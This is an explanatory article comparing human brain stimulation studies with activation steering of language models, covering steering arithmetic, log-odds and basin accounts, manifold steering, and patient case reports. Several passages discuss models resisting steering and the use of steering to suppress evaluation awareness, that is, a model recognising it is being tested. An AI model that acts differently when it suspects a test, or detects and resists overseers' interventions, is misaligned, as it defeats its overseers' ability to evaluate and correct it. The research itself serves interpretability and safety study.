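# What human brain stimulation studies suggest about steering model activations

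## What brain stimulation and activation steering do

Brain stimulation means changing a brain's activity with electric current, which doctors deliver through electrodes or induce with a magnetic field. Activation steering does something comparable to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. While the model is running, a researcher alters the numbers it computes to produce its next word, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers (a vector) to them. This changes the model's behaviour without retraining it or rewriting its instructions.

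Developers are interested in using steering to control models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cite experiments in which an added vector made models more honest, less inclined to flatter their users, or harder to trick into breaking their rules. Researchers know less about what else steering does to a model. Studies of human brain stimulation may help, because surgeons have been electrically stimulating the brains of awake patients for about 150 years, and patients can describe the experience. Few researchers have compared brain stimulation with steering, so most of the evidence comes from studies done for other purposes, such as planning operations or changing a model's output.

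### Stimulating a human brain

Much of the human evidence comes from people with epilepsy that drugs do not control. Surgeons can sometimes cure them by cutting out the tissue where the seizures begin. As the neuroscientist Christof Koch explains in Scientific American's *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience* (2021), they have to remove enough to stop the seizures without leaving the patient unable to speak, see or walk. So before the operation they place disk-shaped electrodes under the tough membrane that covers the brain, or push needle-like ones into the tissue. According to *Local entrainment of oscillatory activity induced by direct brain stimulation in humans* (2017), the electrodes stay in for a few weeks. During that time doctors record where seizures start and use intracranial stimulation, passing current through the electrodes, to find out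 what each spot does.

The doctor chooses the site, the strength of the current, the frequency of the pulses and how long they last. *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex*, a 2026 study of a region on the inner faces of the two hemispheres, describes a fairly typical procedure. The team sent 50 pulses a second between two neighbouring contacts for five seconds, starting at 1 milliampere and rising in half-milliampere steps to at most 6. They stopped as soon as the patient showed a response, or when the recording showed afterdischarges, which are bursts of abnormal activity that outlast the current and can grow into a seizure. The patients did not know when the current was on or where it was going. Other teams start much lower. In *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* (2016), the current started at 0.1 milliamperes and went no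 higher than 3. Stimulation is still coarse compared with the size of a nerve cell, since a surface electrode covers 6 to 10 square millimetres and Koch estimates that its current can affect a million cells or more.

Brain stimulation can produce many kinds of response. The cingulate study listed fifteen kinds of symptom, including movements, pain, urges to move, smells, memories and emotions. An observer can see a twitch or hear a patient stop counting aloud, but has to rely on the patient's report for a smell or a wave of fear, so how the doctor asks matters a lot. *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* (2011) used open questions ("Did you hear, see, or feel anything strange?") and repeated them on sham trials, in which the patient expects current but the doctor delivers none. Without sham trials, it is hard to tell whether a response was caused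 by the current or by being asked.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment that continues for years. The hardware consists of electrodes deep in the brain, a pulse generator in the chest, a cable under the skin connecting them, and an external controller that lets the patient or doctor change the settings (*Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of Alzheimer’s disease*, 2025). The settings are commonly 1 to 3.5 volts and 130 to 185 pulses a second, with each pulse lasting 60 to 210 millionths of a second (*Focused Modulation of Brain Activity*, 2025). DBS is standard care for Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and dystonia (a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions), but is still experimental for depression and Alzheimer's disease. In *Deep brain stimulation think tank*, Fleeting, Gunduz and colleagues (2026) report that about 300,000 devices have been implanted worldwide, and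 describe a shift from fixed settings towards devices that respond to signals from the patient's own brain.

With DBS, the response that matters is a change in symptoms, such as less tremor, a steadier walk or a better mood. *Has Deep Brain Stimulation Shown Its Full Potential in Treatment-Resistant Depression?* (2025) found studies in which stimulation had lasted from one week to eleven years. Implants are therefore the best source of evidence on how people come to regard a changed state after living with it, which a five-second trial cannot show.

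Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) needs no surgery, so researchers can use it on healthy volunteers. Rothwell (2018) explains the method in *Transcranial brain stimulation*. A coil held against the head produces a magnetic field that rises to 1 tesla or more and falls within a millisecond, which induces a current in the brain beneath. The researcher sets the coil's position and the intensity, number and timing of the pulses. A common type of coil stimulates 2 to 4 square centimetres of cortex, the brain's outer layer, and its effect falls off quickly with depth. One pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle on the other side of the body twitch. A pulse over the visual cortex about 60 milliseconds or more after a picture flashes up can stop the person from seeing it. Several hundred pulses in a short period can have effects that last for minutes or hours after the pulses end. Doctors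 use repeated TMS to treat depression that other treatments have not relieved.

In 1874 the American physician Roberts Bartholow pushed needle electrodes into the brain of a patient whose tumour had eaten through her skull. A weak current produced painful tingling and muscle contractions on the opposite side of her body, according to a digest of Bartholow's account in that September's *Monthly Summary*. A stronger current produced convulsions and a coma, and she died soon afterwards. The digest attributes her death to her disease, but Koch thinks the experiment probably hastened it. Experimenters in those years judged the strength of a current by how it felt on their own tongues, according to *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation* (2021). Victor Horsley brought stimulation into epilepsy surgery in 1886, and Fedor Krause used it to draw the first accurate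 map of the human motor strip, according to *Stimulation and Neuromodulation in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (2017). Working in Montreal from the 1930s to the 1950s, Wilder Penfield extended the mapping to speech, hearing, vision and memory. His patients were awake and, unlike the monkeys in earlier experiments, could describe what they felt, as *A little history goes a long way* (2020) notes. TMS followed in 1985, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved DBS in the late 1990s.

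### Steering a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and another component transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

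What matters for steering is that the layers work by addition. The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. A researcher with access to the running model can therefore add a contribution too, and the later layers will process it along with the rest. In symbols:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength, which plays roughly the part that current plays in brain stimulation. A popular way to find v, as Barez and colleagues describe it, is to run the model on two contrasting sets of text, average its activations (the vectors at the chosen layer) over each set, and subtract:

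v = (mean of h over set A) − (mean of h over set B)

Real residual streams have thousands of numbers at each position, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that two cheerful texts produce the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and that two gloomy texts produce (0, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 1). The cheerful mean is (3, 1, 1) and the gloomy mean is (1, 2, 1), so v = (2, −1, 0). Now the model processes a new sentence, and its activation at the same layer is h = (1, 1, 3). With a strength of 2,

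h′ = (1, 1, 3) + 2 × (2, −1, 0) = (5, −1, 3)

and the next layer carries on from there. A strength of −1 would give (−1, 2, 3) and push the model towards gloom.

Steering does not change the third number. The two cheerful texts differed from each other there, but the cheerful and gloomy sets had the same average, so the subtraction cancelled it. If the researcher had used only the first text of each set, v would have been (2, 0, −1), and steering would have shifted the third number more because of those two particular texts than because of cheerfulness. The example also shows why strength needs care. At α = 2, the added vector has a length of about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for the original activation. If α were much higher, little of the original sentence would be left for the later layers to work on.

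The simple method in use today goes back to *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, where Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called it activation addition. They ran the model on the single word "Love" and again on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference while the model completed another sentence. They used only this pair of words, rather than averaging over sets of text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered model with a declaration of love.

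In another test, Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, with a vector for weddings and counted how often its completions contained wedding-related words. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions did, compared with about 2% without steering. The team says the middle layers work best, but in this test the effect peaked at layer 6 of the model's 48 and then declined.

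The same paper lists forerunners of the idea. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to nudge a model's activations as it wrote, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by running a new optimisation for each one. Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2023 to make models more truthful. Activation addition mostly reduced the computation needed, since it takes only two short runs of the model and a subtraction, with no training.

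Researchers can also build a steering vector by training a simple classifier to detect a property from the activations and using the classifier's weights as the direction, or by searching for the vector that best produces a desired output. Some recent methods move the activations along a curve instead of a straight line.

The other common technique is to clamp a learned feature. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's activations down into features, each with its own direction and, in good cases, a recognisable meaning. They then hold one feature at a fixed value whatever the text is about, as Anthropic did in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the feature's current value is a, its target value is c and its direction is d, clamping is equivalent to adding (c − a)d to the activations. Clamping is therefore a form of steering whose strength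 varies from token to token.

Barez and colleagues conclude that steering changes behaviours such as refusal, helpfulness and style, but that a vector built from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks. They would use it alongside other tools, not as a safety measure on its own. Telling the model in words what to do is a simpler alternative, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that steering methods still struggle to outperform it. The paper explains this partly by the fact that a prompt changes the model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas the plain formula adds the same αv wherever the researcher applies it. Steering methods that imitated the uneven pattern did better.

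### What to ask of a stimulated brain and a steered model

The same four questions apply to brain stimulation and activation steering: whether the intervention induces something like an emotion, whether the subject recognises the effect as foreign, how the subject explains it, and what else changes.

Recognition concerns ownership, which here means that the subject takes an induced feeling, thought or act to be its own. If current makes a patient's arm rise and she says that she felt like stretching, she owns the movement. If she says that the doctor moved her arm, she disowns it. Either answer could in principle accompany the same movement, so the doctor can't learn about ownership by watching only the arm.

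The patient who felt like stretching may also be confabulating, which means inventing a false explanation of one's own behaviour or state and sincerely believing it. But the current might have caused a real wish to stretch, which then moved her arm. In that case, her explanation would be incomplete but not false. Identifying a confabulation requires independent knowledge of the cause, and stimulation experiments are useful partly because the experimenter has some of that knowledge.

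"Confabulation" and "ownership" have narrower meanings when applied to a language model. Suppose a researcher adds the wedding vector to a model's activations, and the model mentions weddings in a reply about train times. Asked why, it answers that weddings are a common reason to travel. This answer can be called a confabulation by analogy because it leaves out the vector, but the label implies nothing about sincerity. Likewise, "ownership" refers only to the content of the model's reports.

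The restriction is there because a patient's report is stronger evidence of experience than a model's. When a patient says she felt afraid, that is evidence that she did. It is fallible, since people misremember and take hints from the person asking, but nobody seriously doubts that patients have experiences to report. Whether a model's report is evidence of any experience is disputed, because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings and could describe fear fluently whether or not they felt anything. Researchers can still check a model's report of whether someone added a vector, and which one.

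## How far the two interventions are alike in mechanism

Electrodes and steering vectors both change activity inside a system while it is running, and the rest of the system then responds to that change. From this similarity alone, we could learn little about models from results in patients. The likeness extends further, but more in some respects than in others, so it helps to know which before comparing results.

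### Acting on a place, acting on a concept

Current from an electrode can affect nearby neurons regardless of what they encode. *Direct Electrical Stimulation in Electrocorticographic Brain–Computer Interfaces* explains that current can make the inside of a neuron more positive, which causes it to fire, or more negative, which can stop it from firing. The surgeon chooses the site but has little control over which cells respond. *Selective recruitment of cortical neurons by electrical stimulation* describes how hard it is to predict which cells, if any, will fire. According to *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation*, current in the motor cortex can produce a movement, inhibit one or do nothing.

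The effect can still be specific where neighbouring neurons encode similar things. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation in the visual cortex, describes a patient who saw a "blue, purple colour" when current passed through one electrode. The same electrode later recorded its largest response when the patient looked at blue-purple. The review also covers experiments on area MT of the monkey brain, where neurons that prefer the same direction of motion sit together in columns. Monkeys watched a cloud of dots and reported which way it was drifting. When experimenters sent 10 microamperes into one column, the monkeys reported its preferred direction more often. At 80 microamperes the bias vanished and the monkeys got worse at the task, probably because the current had spread to cells with other preferences. Moving the electrode by about a tenth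 of a millimetre also abolished the bias.

A steering vector acts on a concept, whose direction researchers find by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average activations on a contrasting set. This works wherever the direction lies in the residual stream. No clinical electrode can do the same in a patient. A surgeon would have to record huge numbers of neurons while the patient was cheerful and again while she was gloomy, then stimulate the same cells to reproduce the difference.

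Steering can also change properties the researcher didn't mean to change. Suppose a later layer measures formality by adding the first two numbers of the residual stream. Each unit of steering with the earlier cheerfulness vector, (2, −1, 0), then also raises the formality reading by 2 − 1 = 1. This happens because directions for different concepts overlap, whereas an electrode has unwanted effects because unrelated cells lie close together.

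### Spread, duration and adaptation

In the brain, the effects of a current follow existing connections. Solomon, Kragel and colleagues (2018), in *Medial temporal lobe functional connectivity predicts stimulation-induced theta power*, gave 26 epilepsy patients half-second bursts of current through electrodes in a region important for memory. After each burst, slow rhythms grew stronger at sites with close functional links to the stimulated one and hardly changed at weakly linked sites. This happened mainly when the electrode was in or near white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring. Stimulating a hub, a site with strong links to many regions, produced no reliable change in those regions, perhaps because the effect dispersed. In 94 patients, Khambhati, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans*,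 also found that changes in the coordination between regions depended on the strength and location of the current.

A steering vector also spreads through existing connections, but only forwards. It directly affects only the layers above the injection point, and attention can carry its effects only to later token positions. The effects can reach earlier layers only through the words the model writes, which it then reads as input. Brain regions, by contrast, mostly connect in both directions, and current can even set off impulses that travel backwards along nerve fibres.

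Adding a steering vector doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Text the model wrote while steered stays in the conversation and may influence what follows, but starting a new conversation removes it. A brain can't be restarted in this way, and the effects of repeated TMS can outlast the pulses by hours. Longer experience of stimulation can also change how the tissue works. Cicmil and Krug describe monkeys that learned to detect very weak currents in the primary visual cortex. As the monkeys improved at this, they got worse at seeing faint objects in the corresponding part of the visual field. Retraining on the visual task restored their sight but made them worse at detecting the current.

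The brain also adapts to interference as it happens. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018), Fetsch, Odean and colleagues used light to silence small groups of motion-sensitive neurons that they had genetically modified to respond to it. The monkeys became less likely to report the direction those neurons preferred, but the bias shrank over tens of minutes. The researchers suspect that other brain areas came to rely less on the silenced neurons. The silencing also had little effect when the moving dots stayed on the screen for more than about a third of a second. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* cites cases where the effect of an intervention reversed when the animal's behavioural state changed.

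A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so it cannot adapt to steering from one conversation to the next, but it can sometimes compensate within an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that Llama-3.3-70B occasionally breaks off, says that something is wrong and returns to the question while the steering continues.

### Steering as a change in the odds

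None of this explains why the same intervention can have no effect in one setting and a large effect in another. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on Bayesian inference, a standard way of updating probabilities as evidence comes in. They treat a model's "belief" in a concept as a probability, which they estimate from its answers. If the concept is a ruthless personality, for example, the belief is the probability that the model answers as a ruthless person would.

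A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. In this account, examples in the prompt supply evidence, and steering shifts the prior, the belief that the model starts with:

log-odds = kα + b + γNᵠ

Here α is the steering strength, k is the change in log-odds per unit of strength, and b is the log-odds without steering or examples. N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ scales their effect. The exponent q is less than 1, so each additional example adds less than the one before.

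Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability of giving the ruthless answer. Its log-odds are ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, so steering has to add about 4.6 to reach it. Adding half of that brings the log-odds to −2.3, a probability of only 9%, and adding the other half raises the probability by 41 percentage points. A further 4.6 would take the model to 99%. If the model had started at 0.01%, the first 4.6 would have raised the probability to only about 1%, and an observer might well conclude that steering had no effect.

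Examples in the prompt can make up part of the difference. If γ were 1 and q were 0.5, reaching 50% without steering would take about 21 examples, because the square root of 21 is roughly 4.6. If steering contributed 2.3, it would take only about five. Near the crossover, a slightly stronger vector or a few more examples can therefore change the model's behaviour abruptly.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, with yes/no questions about five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. They fitted the constants at some steering strengths and predicted the answers at others. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at r = 0.98. But the formula fails at high strengths, and steering had no clear effect in some other models. The team tested only concepts with two alternatives and vectors built by subtracting averages.

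The dot-watching monkeys behaved similarly. Fetsch and colleagues explain that subtracting the activity of neurons that prefer one direction from that of neurons that prefer the opposite direction gives a quantity proportional to the log of a likelihood ratio, the statistical weight of the evidence. Stimulating one group affects choices much as extra moving dots would. It also affects confidence, which the researchers measured by sometimes offering a small guaranteed reward as an alternative to a larger one that the monkey got only if its choice was correct. In earlier experiments with current, confidence shifted by about as much as choices did, so the monkeys bet as if they had seen the motion that the current added.

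The parallel is limited because steering contributes the same amount in the formula for models whatever the prompt contains, while the contribution of stimulation in monkeys depends on the size of the reward. At one site in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, the current was equivalent to about 30% less added visual evidence when the animal was working for a large reward than for a small one.

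### Basins that absorb small pushes

Recent work suggests why models tolerate a good deal of steering. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations from several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by varying amounts in a chosen direction, then measured whether the next few layers drew the resulting points together or spread them apart. The layers drew points together around activations from real text, but there was usually a barrier between one real activation and another where they spread points apart. The team calls the compressed regions basins. They are similar to bowls holding a ball, which rolls back after a small nudge but goes over the rim into the next bowl after a big enough one.

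On this view, steering works when it moves an activation into a different basin. The team found neighbouring basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of the reply, strongly enough to reach the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and its later activations fell in the refusal basin without further steering. To get the same result, researchers usually apply a weaker push at every token.

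A fixed steering strength will be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others. The team steered English text towards Chinese and compared the best fixed strength with a strength chosen for each token to move its activation to the middle of the Chinese basin. On text unlike the tuning text, choosing the strength for each token raised the share of next tokens in Chinese from 75% to 78% and reduced the share clearly not in Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gain is modest, but it shows that the basins are useful for more than visualizing the data.

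The basin account may be compatible with the log-odds formula, although they seem to conflict because even a tiny push has some effect in the formula. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions. If some questions start closer to the edge of a basin than others, a gradually stronger push will move more of them over the edge, and the average will rise smoothly. Neither paper tests this explanation.

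In brains, too, some effects of stimulation last and others fade. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, researchers used light to activate neurons in the hypothalamus of mice. Activity there during aggression lies along a line of nearly stable states. When pulses moved activity along that line, it fell back only part of the way after each one, so the effects built up until about the third pulse. When the researchers activated a different group of cells, the response died away after every pulse. In both the mouse and the model, the effect of an intervention seems to last if it leads to a state that the system can maintain by itself.

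### Will steering stop working?

If later layers correct small pushes, larger models might correct more of them. A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, makes a similar prediction. It compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which most people dislike but do not act on, and strong steering to obsessive-compulsive disorder or a schizophrenic delusion, which changes behaviour but also makes the person less capable. Steering is useful only between those extremes, and the author expects the usable range to shrink as models get better at understanding their own output. The main worry concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which some researchers use steering to suppress. The author sees this as making the model believe something false.

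To imitate that case, the author had Claude run a test on several sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. The question was what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each strength, Claude measured how often the model answered "owl" and how well it did on five simple programming questions. Over a range of strengths, the smaller models gave the wrong answer but could still program. The larger ones became incoherent before they called the caracara an owl. The three smaller models showed the same pattern on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet.

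This evidence is thin because it comes from three questions and one simple method, tested on one family of models. The author concedes that a firmly known fact may be harder to dislodge than a vague judgement, such as whether a conversation is a test. The trend with size is more worrying than the failure in the largest models, because the same crude vector was used on every model.

Several readers objected to the psychiatric analogy. One preferred a comparison with drugs, because a drug's effect depends on the dose, and people who know they have taken something can resist it or go along with it. The author replied that a vector can be specific enough to make a model bring up rabbits in every conversation, which no drug does to people. An electrode is more specific than a drug but less specific than a vector. It can make someone see a particular colour or make a particular movement, but nobody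 knows how to use it to produce a chosen belief. Another reader thought that the brain's own chemical signals are a lot like steering vectors, but pointed out that the brain makes hormones itself, has learned to respond to them, and is exposed to them much more widely than a model is to a vector added at one layer. A model has not been trained to respond to the vectors that researchers add.

A third objection was that resistance probably comes from self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for disturbances to earlier parts. The author largely accepts this for the Gemma results, and suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly across more layers. The basin findings also fit self-repair. If self-repair is the cause, a model can recover from a vector without detecting it, much as a person can keep their balance on a moving bus without thinking about it. Recovery alone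 would therefore not be evidence that the model had recognised an outside influence.

Another reader likened the method to 14th-century surgery and suggested that the activations of larger models may lie on more complicated curved surfaces. Adding a straight vector would then push them off the surface, into a range they never normally occupy. If so, better methods might keep working on larger models.

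### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, developed such a method at the interpretability company Goodfire. They found that a model's activations for the months of the year lie roughly on a manifold (a smooth curve or surface), in this case a closed loop. If the months were evenly spaced round a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0), the midpoint of a straight line from January to July would be (0, 0), which is equally far from all twelve months and represents none of them. Manifold steering would instead follow the circle and reach April halfway.

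Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the curve shifted its answer through neighbouring values in order, for instance from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made the answer jump between values that are not neighbours, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows straight-line steering producing words that are not days of the week. Averaged over weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs were 2.8 times closer to the model's normal ones when steering followed the curve than when it followed a straight line.

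This supports the idea that leaving the normal range of activations causes some of steering's side effects, but it does not show that better geometry would fix steering in large models. The language experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and concepts whose order the researchers already knew, and nobody knows what curve, if any, refusal or flattery follows. Goodfire researchers also wrote much of the basin and log-odds papers, so agreement between the three is weaker support than agreement between separate teams. The forum post also raises the practical objection that if steering needs a better method for each generation of models, anyone who relies on it for safety has to keep finding one in time.

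Neuroscientists have a similar aim. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes "within-manifold" interventions, which change brain activity in ways that the circuit could produce naturally, as an emerging challenge. Stimulation with ordinary electrodes is not designed to do this. Cicmil and Krug suspect that current in the higher visual areas so often produces no sensation partly because the activity it evokes does not match natural activity.

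### Which human findings could carry over

The studies above do not draw conclusions about models from patients, so any transfer is an inference from the mechanisms. The relation between dose and effect is the most likely to transfer. In either system, a weak intervention may have no visible effect, a somewhat stronger one biases the output, and a very strong one disrupts it, as happened in the monkeys at 80 microamperes and in the larger Gemma models with the owl vector. There is also evidence that a person's response to stimulation depends on what they were already doing or feeling. This should have a counterpart in models, because the effect of steering depends heavily on the model's starting log-odds.

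Findings about ownership might also apply to models. If an intervention changes the same internal quantity that ordinary evidence changes, later processing may not distinguish between the two sources, and the subject may treat the result as its own. The monkeys' bets are consistent with this. But a model might be able to detect the effect of a vector that drives activations well outside their normal range, so only direct tests on models can settle the question.

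Other human results depend on the physical details. How often stimulation produces any experience depends on where surgeons happen to place the electrodes, whereas researchers build each steering vector for a concept and usually keep the ones that work. Safe currents and seizure risk have no useful equivalent in a model. The similarity of the mechanisms also does not show that a model steered towards fear feels anything, because the log-odds formula describes only which words the model is likely to produce.

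Long-term results from implants are the hardest to apply to models. Over months or years of DBS, a patient's brain and habits can adjust to the current, whereas a model with fixed weights carries no adjustment to the vector from one conversation to the next. The comparison would be closer if developers kept training a model while they steered it.

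## Case reports from awake patients: induced emotions, urges and memories

Monkeys can bet on a choice, but only human patients can say whether it felt like their own. Since the 1930s, surgeons and neurologists have published case reports of what one or a few patients said while current passed through their brains. Some patients said the doctor had done something to them. Others thought the effect came from themselves, and a few explained it with reasons unrelated to the current.

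### Movements without a wish to move

Penfield often made a patient's hand move by stimulating the motor cortex, then asked the patient about it. In his 1975 book *The Mystery of the Mind*, he recalled that patients always answered, "I didn't do that. You did." When the current made patients vocalise, they said he had pulled the sound out of them. *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain*, a textbook account published by W. W. Norton, notes that these movements surprised the patients because they were involuntary.

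In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), the Yale physiologist José Delgado describes a similar case. Stimulating a man's left parietal cortex closed his right hand, starting with the first two fingers, and kept it shut until the stimulation ended after five seconds. The man carried on with his conversation and knew that he had not moved the hand himself. Delgado then warned him that the current was coming and asked him to keep his fingers straight, but he couldn't. "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," he said.

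Current can also stop an action the patient intends. GBH (2013) reported that Stanford neurologist Josef Parvizi sent 4 milliamperes into the dorsal anterior cingulate of his patient Nate Bennett, who has epilepsy. Bennett lurched forward. He told Parvizi he had been about to say "jinx" but had started stuttering and couldn't get the words out.

These patients could compare what happened with what they had meant to do. A hand moved although the patient didn't want to move it, or Bennett wanted to speak but the words didn't come. That mismatch is probably why they noticed an outside influence.

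Researchers can only guess from an animal's behaviour whether it wanted to move. In one of Delgado's experiments, stimulating a cat's motor cortex made the cat lift a hind leg while it kept purring. When the researchers held the leg down, the cat stopped purring and struggled. Delgado inferred that the current had made the cat want to move as well as lift its leg. He may have been right, but cats also struggle when someone holds their leg without any stimulation.

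### Delgado's patient who always had a reason

Another of Delgado's patients had an electrode in the front part of the internal capsule, a thick band of fibres deep in the brain. Stimulation there made the patient's head turn and body move slowly to one side, as if looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days with similar results. The patient regarded the movements as spontaneous and, whenever someone asked "What are you doing?", gave a sensible reason, such as looking for slippers, hearing a noise or feeling restless.

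Delgado could not tell whether the patient was justifying a movement that the current had caused, or whether the current had caused a hallucination that gave the patient something to look for. If it was a hallucination, the patient who said "I heard a noise" was accurately describing an experience, although there was no noise. The current might also have produced a real feeling of restlessness. The answer about slippers is harder to explain in this way, because the patient would have needed a new and equally specific wish each time. Writers on free will are often less careful than Delgado and retell this story as proof that people make up reasons for actions they did not choose.

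The case is poorly documented. It takes up one paragraph in a book for general readers, and Delgado does not give the patient's age, sex or diagnosis, or the strength of the current. He cites no publication for it, though he does for other findings in the same chapter. He quotes four answers for six stimulations and does not mention sham trials. He could have documented the case better. *Intracerebral Radio Stimulation*, a paper on patients who wore the radio-controlled stimulator he invented, describes tape-recording their conversations and synchronising the tapes with the stimulation.

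The head-turning result came out the same way six times, and there is reason to be wary of that consistency. *Jose Delgado*, a review of his career by Lorusso, Mohan and Jacobs (2022), notes that the effects of stimulation varied widely among his patients and could be unpredictable even within one patient. He later worked mostly on animals, where he could study more consistent effects. The head-turning story may well be true, but it is weak evidence by itself.

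### Laughter and despair

The case of A.K., a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy, is better documented. *Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) reported it in *Nature*, and *The secrets of mirth control* (Singh, 1999) described it for newspaper readers. The surgeons tested 85 sites before her operation. A group of these sites, covering an area about the size of a postage stamp, lay in the left superior frontal gyrus, near the top of the head. A weak current there made her smile, a stronger one made her giggle, and a still stronger one made her laugh loudly.

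The current made A.K. feel merry as well as laugh. Each time, Fried asked her what was so funny, and she attributed her amusement to whatever she was looking at. For example, she told the surgeons, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

Her amusement was apparently real, and people in a silly mood find ordinary things funny, so the surgeons may have looked comical to her. Like the imagined patient who felt like stretching, she may have given an explanation that was incomplete but not false.

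Laughter and amusement can also occur separately. *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation* (Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient who smiled and laughed when current passed through the right cingulate gyrus but felt no mirth. At low voltages the patient smiled only on the left side of the face, and stronger current extended the smile to the right. In another patient, current in the inferior temporal gyrus produced mirth with or without laughter, depending on its intensity. A.K.'s account of the funny surgeons probably depended on feeling amused, since laughter alone need not make anything seem funny.

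Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues reported the opposite emotion, despair, in 1999. Their patient was a 65-year-old woman who had lived with Parkinson's disease for 30 years and had no history of depression. Ten days after surgeons implanted her DBS electrodes, the team was testing the contacts to find the ones that best relieved her stiffness and tremor. The psychiatrist Barbara Schildkrout writes in *Depression With an Uncommon Cause* that within five seconds of the team switching on the lowest contact on the left, in the substantia nigra, the woman leaned her head to the right and began to despair.

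When someone asked why she was crying, she said, "I'm falling down in my head, I no longer wish to live." She called herself worthless and hopeless, wanted to hide in a corner, and said she was crying over herself, "of course". Her despair went away within 90 seconds after the team turned off the current. She was then mildly euphoric for about five minutes, joking with the examiner and pulling his tie, and she remembered the whole episode.

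The team repeated the stimulation twice, with her permission, and the despair came and went each time. Sham stimulation had no effect. Stimulating the next contact up, 2 millimetres away, did not make her sad either, and that contact became part of her successful treatment. These checks make it very unlikely that she was reacting to the operation or to the doctors' questions.

The repeats are also evidence about ownership, because the despair returned even though she knew by then what the current might do. Knowing the likely cause of a feeling evidently does not stop a person from having it, but it might change how she explains it. Someone with a hangover, for example, can feel gloomy about life and blame the wine.

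### An urge to keep going

Parvizi produced a more complicated feeling by stimulating the anterior midcingulate cortex, about 5 centimetres behind the bridge of the nose, in two men with epilepsy. The first man's chest tightened and his heart sped up. He said it was like heading into a storm on the far side of a hill and wondering how to get across (Yong, 2013, *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect*). GBH adds that he compared it to driving on with a half-flat tyre when it was too late to turn back. When asked whether the feeling was negative or positive, he said it was more positive, a sense that he should "push harder".

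The second man felt shaky in the neck, noticed his heart beating harder, and worried that something bad was going to happen. He also felt he had to fight his way through it. Both men had these feelings every time Parvizi's team stimulated the site and never on sham trials. Stimulation 5 millimetres away did not produce them.

Both men used comparisons to describe a feeling that had no object. Neither claimed that there was a storm or attributed the feeling to anything in the room. A.K. immediately gave her amusement an object. This may be because Parvizi asked his patient what he felt, whereas Fried asked A.K. what was making her laugh, which invited her to name a cause. Delgado's "What are you doing?" also implies that the patient is doing something. The wording might explain some of the difference in ownership, though nobody compared the two kinds of question in these patients.

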